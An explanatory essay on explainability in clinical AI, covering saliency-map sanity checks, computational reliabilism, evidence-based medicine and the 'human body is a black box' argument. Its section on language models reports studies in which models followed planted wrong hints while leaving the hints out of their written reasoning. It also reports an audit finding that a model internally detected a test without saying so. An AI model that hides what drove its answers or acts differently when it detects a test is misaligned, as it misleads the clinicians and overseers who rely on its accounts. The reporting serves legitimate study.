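LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), another method, fits a simple function to the black box's outputs for slightly altered copies of the patient's data. The explanation depends on how the data are altered and how close the copies stay to the original.

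### Heat maps and counterfactuals

For scans, the usual explanation is a coloured map of the influential regions, called a heat map or saliency map. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the output. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the broader patterns that a network detects in its later layers, so it highlights whole areas instead of scattered dots.

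Rudin objects that such a map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network. If the map highlights a kidney, the radiologist may assume that the network recognised a kidney. Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images, where nobody can tell whether the network picked out the organ or something else in the same place. With health records, a clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is sensible. She still can't see how the model combined them, as the example with lactate and blood pressure shows.

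A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the patient's data that would have changed the output. Suppose the two-input model triggers an alert at a risk of 0.30, and the patient has a risk of 0.45. With normal blood pressure the risk would have been 0.20, and with normal lactate it would have been 0.15. Either change alone would have prevented the alert, so both explanations are true, and the software needs a rule for choosing which one to display. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered data, which makes it easier to verify than a heat map. But it too describes only the model. For example, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure to normal would stop the alert without curing the infection.

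### The charge of "ersatz understanding"

Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations give users a false impression that they understand the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding". The stated reasons need not be the actual reasons for the prediction, or be causally connected to it. People can check the quality of an interpretable model's explanations before anyone uses the model, but nobody can guarantee in advance that a post hoc explanation will make sense for every future patient.

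Babic and colleagues also worry that explanations may not be robust. Changing a few pixels of a scan might produce a very different explanation, and even experts might be unable to say why. A doctor who saw this would naturally doubt the device. After a mistake, an investigator might have to combine partial explanations of several black boxes that worked together, and could end up further from the cause. People also tend to turn fragments into a story. Medicine has often had to abandon treatments that seemed to make sense, and Babic and colleagues see a similar danger when a doctor combines a tidy explanation with what she already believes.

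They suggest letting users run the model on altered or additional data, partly because people are more willing to accept an algorithm they can interact with. The doctor would in effect choose her own counterfactuals, and every result would come from the model that makes the predictions.

Babic and colleagues mainly object to regulators making explanations a condition for selling a medical device. Researchers trying to improve a model may still find it useful to generate many different approximations and test the resulting hypotheses.

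### Tests of heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps are faithful to the networks they explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Because this erased what the network had learned, a faithful map should have changed a great deal. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which incorporates it, changed very little and resembled the output of a program that only traces edges in a picture. A user could have found these maps convincing even though they revealed almost nothing about what the network had learned.

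Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some of these results may reflect the tasks, including the choice of pictures, more than the methods. If a picture contains one prominent object, maps of quite different networks may all highlight it. Their criticism makes it less certain which methods should fail the checks, but it doesn't show that any of them is faithful.

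Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps located the abnormality, whether the maps changed when they randomised the model, and whether the maps stayed similar when they retrained the model or used another design. Every method failed at least one test. Five failed the randomisation test on images of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and two failed it on images of pneumonia. The maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224 out of 1 for locating a pneumothorax, while a network trained specifically to outline the abnormality scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a specialised network scored 0.596.

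In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven were significantly less accurate than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, where a doctor might most want help. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident.

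A map can miss the abnormality and still be faithful to the model. If a network has learned to recognise a label printed in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the label and score badly against a radiologist's outline. The comparisons with radiologists therefore test the model and the map together. They do show that a doctor shouldn't use the coloured region to locate disease. The randomisation test is better evidence about faithfulness, but passing it is still weak evidence, because a map can change with the model's weights and still misrepresent how the model uses them.

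Later work has extended the problem beyond heat maps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard statistics detected brain activity related to emotion. Méloux and colleagues point to similar false findings in AI, where several families of methods, including some that analyse a network's internal parts, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

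### When methods contradict each other

Two methods can also explain the same prediction differently, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Most had often seen explanation methods disagree, for instance about which inputs mattered most or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. They had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and relied on habits such as choosing a favourite method.

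Explanation methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. In the sepsis example, Shapley's rule gives lactate a credit of 0.20. A method that removes one finding at a time would give it 0.30, because the risk falls from 0.45 to 0.15 without it. A method that adds one finding at a time to the baseline would give it 0.10. Each figure measures something slightly different, but a doctor who sees only "lactate: 0.30" on a screen is unlikely to know what it measures. With more inputs, the methods can also rank them differently.

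Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations, or showing the user more than one to make them think. Averaging explanations may reduce the effect of one method's quirks, but it won't help if all the methods share a fault. If the methods answer different questions, their average may not answer any of them.

### Auditing a model and explaining one result

The best evidence for post hoc methods comes from research on Covid-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied neural networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. The training images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources. The networks performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

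Heat maps helped to show why. Besides the lungs, they often highlighted the edges of the image and the shortcuts that Grote mentions (printed text and the shoulders). The team also trained a second kind of network to alter an X-ray of an uninfected person until the detection network classified it as infected, and the reverse. These altered images, called visual counterfactuals, also showed changes in features unrelated to the disease. The detection networks had partly learned to recognise where an image came from.

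Amann and colleagues give a similar example from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. A model appeared to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the machine the hospital used for intensive care patients. Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let developers catch such faults before clinical validation, which saves time and money.

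In both cases, a test at another hospital could also reveal that something was wrong, but the explanations identified the fault, which a developer needs to know to repair it. They might also have revealed the problem earlier, when no outside data were available. However, Adebayo and others (2022), cited by Hatherley and colleagues, later found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a misleading pattern that nobody already suspects. An auditor can easily recognise text on an X-ray as a shortcut, but might miss a slight difference in contrast between two scanners.

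An auditor can examine hundreds of explanations, compare several methods, and then test what they suggest by changing the images or collecting new ones. She can tolerate a method that is sometimes wrong if it helps her find a fault that she then confirms. A doctor at the bedside has one patient, one explanation and little time, so she usually can't tell whether the explanation is wrong. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations of a model's general behaviour but not of its result for an individual.

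Cinà and colleagues think this separation goes too far. A clinician who notices a strange explanation for one patient can report it, and several such reports may reveal a fault in the whole model. This is a good reason to let clinicians see explanations of models that use health records, but a weaker reason to rely on an explanation when deciding how to treat the patient.

### Language models that write out their reasons

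A large language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. But the steps it writes before answering, called a chain of thought, may have little influence on the answer, even though they look like a record of its reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which misleading features of a question changed models' answers but were not mentioned in their explanations. It calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, because a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

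*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. For each answer, a model had to give up to five reasons and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out the quoted words for one reason at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

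This doesn't prove that the other 90% of the reasons were irrelevant. A good doctor who knows that a patient has a stiff neck and cloudy spinal fluid will suspect meningitis even without being told that the patient also has a fever. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time sets only a lower limit on how much the steps matter. They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The comparison is fragile, since each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three.

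In their second and more informative test, they added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations in these cases, and almost never in those of the other two models. There may be some reason for a model to defer to a confident user, but an explanation that omits the hint conceals what changed the answer. A doctor who typed her own suspicion into the question could get it back with a list of medical reasons and mistake this for an independent opinion. In a further test, worked examples that always had the correct answer in the same position had little effect on any of the models.

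Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They made clinically meaningful changes to the questions, such as replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever", and examined both the models' reasoning and their answers. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, one model, Llama-3.1-8B, still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

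In the 11 models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read, 72.9% of changes to the questions, such as stating that the patient no longer had a fever, affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. The reasoning mentioned the new information in only 10.5% of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer defensible in nearly all of them, but faithful reasoning should still have reflected the change. Because a model might have used the new information without mentioning it, Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy barely changed for most models. They also asked nine of the models to answer without writing any reasoning, and accuracy typically did not fall.

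Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. Unfaithful reasoning, in their terms, also misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative rationale could still help a doctor, who can check each statement against the patient's record and her own knowledge. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point, that a justification can be good even if it isn't what produced the conclusion. The doctor has to judge the rationale as she would an argument for the diagnosis in a textbook.

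On 150 licensing-exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that the explanations for correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than those for incorrect ones, meaning they less accurately reflected what produced the answer. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's good exam results that its explanations are reliable.

All these tests use exam questions, which are much tidier than real cases. Xu and colleagues tested mostly small models, and even the three models Afolabi and colleagues tested are no longer the latest. Newer models may follow misleading hints less often, but there is less reason to expect their written reasoning to be more complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A doctor can learn less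 from what a model writes when the model can work out more of the answer internally.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers could avoid relying on a model's own account if they understood the network itself. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, mainly tried to divide networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. According to the team's update, led by Lindsey, a complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards safety work that can have an effect within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as its members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

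*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for explaining a network's internal activity. The method trains one language model to describe the activity in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the original numbers from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains real information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed signs that the model had detected a test, though its output didn't mention it, and the researchers checked such findings by other means. But the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so in clinical use these explanations would need testing, like other post hoc explanations.

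Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic that networks can be fully explained. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts, and that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He reports that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of one improved image network are easy to interpret. He presents his overall view as a working hypothesis. If he is right, an auditor could search a diagnostic network for neurons that respond to text markers or scanner types. Explaining one patient's result would still require tracing how a very large number of neurons combined to produce it, then making that account short enough for a doctor to use.

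## The case for relying on testing instead of explanation

Because a post hoc explanation needs testing before a doctor can rely on it, several critics of explainable AI conclude that a hospital might do better to test the model itself. In their view, doctors may use a black box to guide care without an explanation if it has predicted well for patients like theirs, and no explanation can make up for poor results.

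### The "false hope" of explaining one result

The best-known statement of this view is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). In it, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to win the trust of health-care staff, show how a system reaches its decisions or reduce bias, despite hopes that they will.

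They do think explanations can describe how a model behaves across many patients. MIT News, summarising a Fortune article about research that Ghassemi co-wrote, likewise reports that explanations can be useful for describing a model's general behaviour but are unreliable or superficial for single decisions. According to Cinà and colleagues, this difference arises because users often can't tell whether the explanation of one result is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

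Heat maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see", as Grote puts it. When a map highlights a kidney, the radiologist can't be sure what the network recognised there. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that some clinical practices already use such maps for quality assurance.

An explanation can help a doctor judge whether a particular result is correct only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 800 patients out of 1,000, and its heat map looks sensible for 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. The map will then look sensible for 720 patients the model got right and 170 it got wrong. A doctor who sees a sensible map can be 81% confident in the answer, compared with 80% without the map.

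Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, adds that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients of a certain kind. Ghassemi also wanted aggressive bias audits and thought explanations could help with them.

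Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, because a hospital can do both. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept that. The disagreement is about whether a hospital should reject a well-tested model because nobody can explain its individual results.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma defend trust in black boxes with a philosophical theory called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek first developed the theory for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019).

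The argument starts from the premise that a doctor should act on a belief about a patient only if she has good reason to hold it. Durán and Jongsma argue that she can have such a reason without transparency, though many people assume otherwise. Suppose a second algorithm reports that a black box classified a mole as melanoma because of its size and colour. The doctor needs a reason to believe this report, which may leave out important variables. If she asks for an explanation of the second algorithm, she will need a reason to believe that explanation too, and the same problem will arise with every further explanation.

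The next premise comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not understand the process. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it gets the dose right most of the time, the staff are justified in believing its answer for the next patient.

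They still need evidence that dose-AI is reliable, and the last premise is that they can get it without looking inside. Durán and Jongsma list four "reliability indicators":

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or merely a quirk of how the developers built the model;
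- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and running such systems;
- the judgement of experts.

The argument about endless explanations is effective against post hoc methods but much less so against readable models, because a doctor who adds up a 2HELPS2B seizure score doesn't need a second algorithm to explain it. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They say their theory does not require it, but in one passage they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they again say that nobody has to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

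Grote finds the theory too vague to guide a hospital. The theory formally defines a reliable system as one whose next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has been right by luck. Grote objects that a model that slightly improves on a bad predecessor would meet this definition. The theory also sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness. Durán and Jongsma reply that they never meant the list of indicators to be complete or ranked, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. This makes the theory more flexible, but a hospital still can't learn from it how much evidence is enough.

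High accuracy alone is not enough to justify relying on a model. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of his face. He divides indicators of reliability into technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by the relevant communities, so a model can score well on the first and fail on the others.

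This answer works for faces because nobody has good scientific grounds for linking their shape to crime. Medical knowledge is often too incomplete to judge whether a link is plausible, so a reliabilist has to depend more on tests in new settings.

The approach still has supporters. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) differs from Durán on several points but agrees that transparency is the wrong standard for judging machine learning. It argues that people can manage the risks of these systems without first solving the problems that cause them.

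### What evidence-based medicine requires

Evidence-based medicine asks doctors to base care on the best available research, and it ranks types of research by how well they guard against bias. In the usual order, as Grote describes it, expert opinion is at the bottom. Above it are case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and then cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Randomized controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, rank highest. Laboratory research on mechanisms is valued mainly for helping to interpret clinical results.

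McCoy and colleagues argue in *Believing in black boxes* (2022) that a model can meet these standards without being explainable. They compare explaining a model to describing a treatment's mechanism, which evidence-based medicine already ranks below statistical evidence that the treatment works. They add that doctors use many drugs whose mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear. Blackman and Veerapen quote the paper at length in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications that were divided on whether explainability is necessary.

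McCoy and colleagues also give an example of a plausible mechanism that misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats can kill people who have had a heart attack, so it seemed sensible to give these patients drugs that suppress such rhythms. But the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. A doctor who judged the treatment by its explanation would have approved it. McCoy and colleagues therefore value explainability only as a means to other things, such as trust and control.

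Their opponents point out that evidence-based medicine also requires a doctor to appraise the evidence critically and judge whether it applies to her patient, which may be hard if she doesn't know what the model relied on. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can appraise how the developers built and tested the model, just as she would the methods of a drug trial. This is a good answer if the developers publish that information. A company could keep its formula secret and still satisfy Blackman and Veerapen, as long as it described its training data and reported its test results.

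Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but developers with limited data don't necessarily find the best model of either kind. The argument therefore supports comparing candidates by testing them, and a readable model may perform best, as one did on the pneumonia data.

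### A ladder of tests

Whether a model counts as "well tested" depends on which tests it has passed. The tests form a rough progression, each usually slower and more expensive than the one before.

| Test | What the testers do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Run the model on past patients whom the developers set aside before training | The model learned patterns that recur in the same records |
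| Another hospital | Run it on past patients from a different place | The patterns hold outside the original hospital |
| Silent running | Run it on current patients without showing staff the results | The model works on live data and gives its answers in time |
| Randomized trial | Provide care with or without the tool, as chance decides, and compare outcomes | Using the tool helps patients |

A good score on held-out data is the easiest test result to get and to inflate. Durán notes that developers can artificially raise accuracy by choosing the data carefully and adjusting a model's settings. Even without such inflation, the score is weak evidence of how the model will perform at other hospitals, because the held-out patients passed through the same scanners and wards as the training patients.

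Data from another hospital can expose a model that depends on such local details. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in Copenhagen and at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Testing at a second hospital can still miss a fault that both hospitals share, as the asthma rule showed. DeGrave and colleagues, who exposed the shortcuts in Covid-19 detectors, held that external data were not enough and that testers must also examine what a model relies on, according to *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*. Many developers have not even tested widely on external data. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review, found that only a few of its studies used data from several outside institutions.

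Silent running catches problems that tests on stored records miss. For example, a database may list a lactate result under 2 p.m., when a nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it at 3 p.m. A model tested on those records will seem to detect sepsis an hour earlier than it could have on the ward. Silent running also shows how many alerts staff would receive on each shift and whether the live data are good enough. Grote cites a model for diabetic retinopathy that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

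A randomized trial compares outcomes for patients treated with and without the tool. Random assignment tends to make the two groups similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, so a large enough difference in outcomes is probably due to the tool. Unlike silent running, a trial also tests what staff do with the alerts. An accurate model will fail if nurses ignore its alerts or learn nothing new from them.

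Such trials need many patients. If 10% of patients die under usual care and the tool would reduce this to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Cinà and colleagues also note that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. A further problem is that a trial tests one version of a model, which the developer may have retrained before the results appear.

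Grote's main objection is that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs. Researchers often expect a drug to have a similar effect outside the trial if the trial included the relevant kinds of patients. A model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city if that hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. Defenders of testing can accept this point, but they would then have to support retesting a model at each hospital that installs it and monitoring it afterwards, which is much more demanding than requiring a single successful trial.

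### The unusual patient

Even a thorough test mostly measures how a model performs on groups. Imagine that a model is right about 940 of 980 ordinary patients but only 10 of 20 transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it is right about transplant patients only half the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would help, but 20 patients are too few for a precise estimate. Getting 10 out of 20 right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

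Reliabilists can reply that reliability always concerns a particular range of cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls a system reliable for a task if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. But every patient belongs to many groups at once. An 80-year-old woman with a transplanted kidney belongs with the elderly patients, the transplant patients and the patients on her ward, and the model may have a different track record for each group.

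This matters most when the doctor and the model disagree. She could defer to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that which one is more reliable may depend on how specific the comparison is. The model might be better than the average doctor but worse than this specialist, or better across all patients combined but worse for those with transplants. The paper concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements.

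Blackman and Veerapen think that a doctor can judge whether a model applies to an unusual patient much as she judges whether a drug trial does. If the model's training data included few people of her patient's age or ethnicity, she should trust it less. To do this, she needs a description of the data, not an explanation of the prediction. The method works for characteristics that the developers recorded and published, but it will not alert her to a rare combination of findings that nobody counted.

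Software may be able to warn her about some of those cases. Durán and Jongsma accept Grote's suggestion that an estimate of the model's uncertainty could be another indicator of reliability. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* mentions a "reject option", which lets a model return no answer. These estimates also need testing, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence for a kind of patient missing from its training data.

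Defenders of testing can also question whether explanations would do any better. A post hoc explanation may be wrong just when a patient's case is unusual, and the doctor is unlikely to notice. A readable model is a stronger alternative to testing, because the doctor can see what it leaves out, such as the brain haemorrhage in the 2HELPS2B example.

### Justifying the decision

Durán and Jongsma think a reliable prediction is not enough to justify treatment. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can believe the prediction and have good reasons for what they do. Explaining how the algorithm estimated the risk would not settle their disagreement, which is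 about how to weigh the harm of needless treatment against the harm of delay.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In their response, Durán and Jongsma agree that how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions remains an open question. They think a doctor should at least understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, though they don't expect doctors to become programmers.

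A critic may doubt that she can do this without knowing why the model produced its output. Holm (2023) sets out an argument of this kind in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Clinicians are responsible for how they use the evidence about a patient, so they must be able to justify their judgements, which seems to support requiring explanations of opaque outputs.

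Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can consult a model without obeying it. They compare its output to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors still weigh them alongside everything else they know. A doctor can justify starting antibiotics by citing the patient's fever, low blood pressure and test results, together with an alert from a model with a good record.

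They also argue that a doctor doesn't need a model to explain its treatment recommendations. If she has other evidence, she can use it to justify her choice. If she has none, she can't judge whether the explanation is correct, so she has to rely on the model's test results anyway.

The dilemma leaves out the common case in which a doctor has some evidence and the model contradicts it. A faithful explanation could show her which finding to question, as with the lactate raised by a seizure. If she sees only the alert and the model's past error rate, she can examine the patient again or order another test, but she has less idea what to check.

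## The argument that the human body is itself a black box

McCoy and colleagues compared an unexplained model to a drug with an unknown mechanism. They were drawing on a broader argument that doctors already treat bodies they only partly understand, so it seems odd to refuse a useful model because nobody understands how it works. The slogan for this argument, that the human body is itself a black box, comes from Duke, where it was a response to a more specific question.

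### Where the phrase comes from

In *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), the anthropologist Elish describes how the Duke team prepared Sepsis Watch for use. She spent about 20 hours interviewing technologists, clinicians and administrators there, and another 15 observing the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. An unnamed researcher complained to her that it was easy to call the team's machine learning a black box, "but the human body is a black box!" Elish adds that sepsis is like one black box inside another.

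A researcher on the project also told her that people who ask to interpret a model really want to understand causes. Since nobody fully understands what causes sepsis, interpreting the model could not have satisfied them. The team couldn't prove how the model worked, so they felt they had to be even more rigorous in proving that it did.

Elish connects this to a quarrel among machine-learning researchers. At a conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that their field had become alchemy, because its methods often worked without anyone knowing why. He thought this might be unacceptable in health care. Yann LeCun of Facebook replied that ignoring methods that work better, just because the theory hasn't caught up, is like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. A Sepsis Watch researcher said that medicine has nothing like Newton's laws, and that new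 research rapidly debunks even knowledge that seems reliable.

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, including Elish, belonged to the team and used the remark as the title of their 2019 paper, *The Human Body is a Black Box*. The text is more cautious than the title and calls the body a black box only "in many ways" or "in some cases".

### The argument in four premises

Sendak and colleagues object to treating explainability as the main way to make clinical models trustworthy and accountable. They give four reasons:

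1. Clinicians may not want to turn their attention from patients to technology.
2. Clinicians already use information, such as laboratory results, without fully understanding how it arises.
3. Doctors can often apply medical knowledge without knowing the causes of an illness.
4. Researchers don't agree on what "explainable" means, and an explanation is only useful for some further purpose.

They conclude that developers should look for other ways to achieve trust and accountability. In their view, a clinical decision still needs an explanation even though a model's output doesn't, and staff have to do a good deal of work to get from the output to the decision.

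The evidence about what clinicians want is mixed. Physicians surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe ranked explanations highest. But a doctor who wants a one-sentence explanation may not want to examine and debug the software, as some advocates of explainable AI hope. Sendak and colleagues also mention Intermountain Health Care, which cut its rate of pressure sores by 80% after reducing 30 pages of guidelines to two simple measures. Staff may be able to look up the reasons for such measures, but they seldom need to in routine care.

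The lack of an agreed definition is a weaker reason. Sepsis has no agreed definition either, so the Duke team chose one and trained a model to predict cases that met it. A hospital can likewise decide what it wants explained, and to whom, and then check whether a model provides that explanation.

### The comparison with laboratory tests

A doctor who orders a blood test usually knows its sensitivity and specificity, but often doesn't know how the laboratory gets the result. Sendak and colleagues think she can use a model's output in much the same way. They are right that someone can use a result without understanding how it arises.

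A laboratory specialist, however, knows the chemical reaction behind the lactate test, can check the machine against a sample of known concentration, and can say what might distort a reading. Nobody can give a comparable account of how a large neural network arrives at a score. A hospital also cannot calibrate a sepsis score against patients who certainly have sepsis, except in the clearest cases, because experts disagree about who has it.

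Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors trust laboratories partly because regulators make sure the tests are reliable. They acknowledge that the regulation of machine learning in health care was still at an early stage when they wrote, so each hospital had to do much of this work itself. The comparison therefore supports using a model that someone has checked as strictly as a laboratory test, but it gives doctors no reason to assume that any particular model has been checked that way.

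### When results are more reliable than theory

Alex London, the philosopher who wrote of a "lethal prejudice", developed a philosophical version of the argument in 2019. He traces the demand for explanations back to Aristotle, who distinguished between people who know why their methods work and people who know only from experience that they do. For example, someone might know from experience that eating chicken keeps people healthy without knowing that this is because the meat is lean. Modern structural engineers have both kinds of knowledge, since they can calculate what load a bridge will bear and explain each choice in the design.

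London denies that medicine is like this. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. Some plausible theories have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. A series of trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed lung cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

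London argues that where doctors know so little about causes, carefully testing whether something works matters more than having a theory of why it does. He concludes that a blanket requirement for explainable models is unfounded and could harm patients. But he doesn't want doctors to trust every accurate model, and he thinks regulators should limit each one to the specific tasks for which it has been verified. He also thinks developers should compare models with usual care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients.

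London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* also cites decades of research in which algorithms often outperformed clinicians at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. Those algorithms were relatively simple, so the research supports using algorithms but gives no reason to prefer a black box to a readable one.

London's argument is effective against anyone who wants a theory of the disease before using a model, but many people who ask for explanations want much less. People could question the asthma rule without a complete theory of pneumonia because they knew that asthma is dangerous and that hospitals treat asthmatics aggressively.

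London doesn't think the case shows that models must be readable. Like Caruana, he sees the danger in how a hospital might have used the predictions, not in the predictions themselves. He adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatics are in great danger without intensive care. That is true only if the records included enough asthmatics who hadn't received it. If hospitals sent nearly all of them to intensive care, more data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, and the best safeguard would still have been someone who knew about asthma and could read the model.

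### Lithium and anaesthetics

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium, which steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, has been part of modern psychiatry for about 75 years. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that researchers still can't fully explain how it works.

Researchers have plenty of theories about how lithium works. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* reviews one that involves cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells. In the 1980s the author's laboratory showed that lithium blocked a cyclic AMP response in patients. If this were the main mechanism, researchers should have been able to develop useful drugs that target the pathway more precisely, but they haven't. Another theory, that lithium works by depleting inositol in overactive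 nerve cells, dominated research for two decades. More recent work examines lithium's effects on the immune system, biological rhythms and mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

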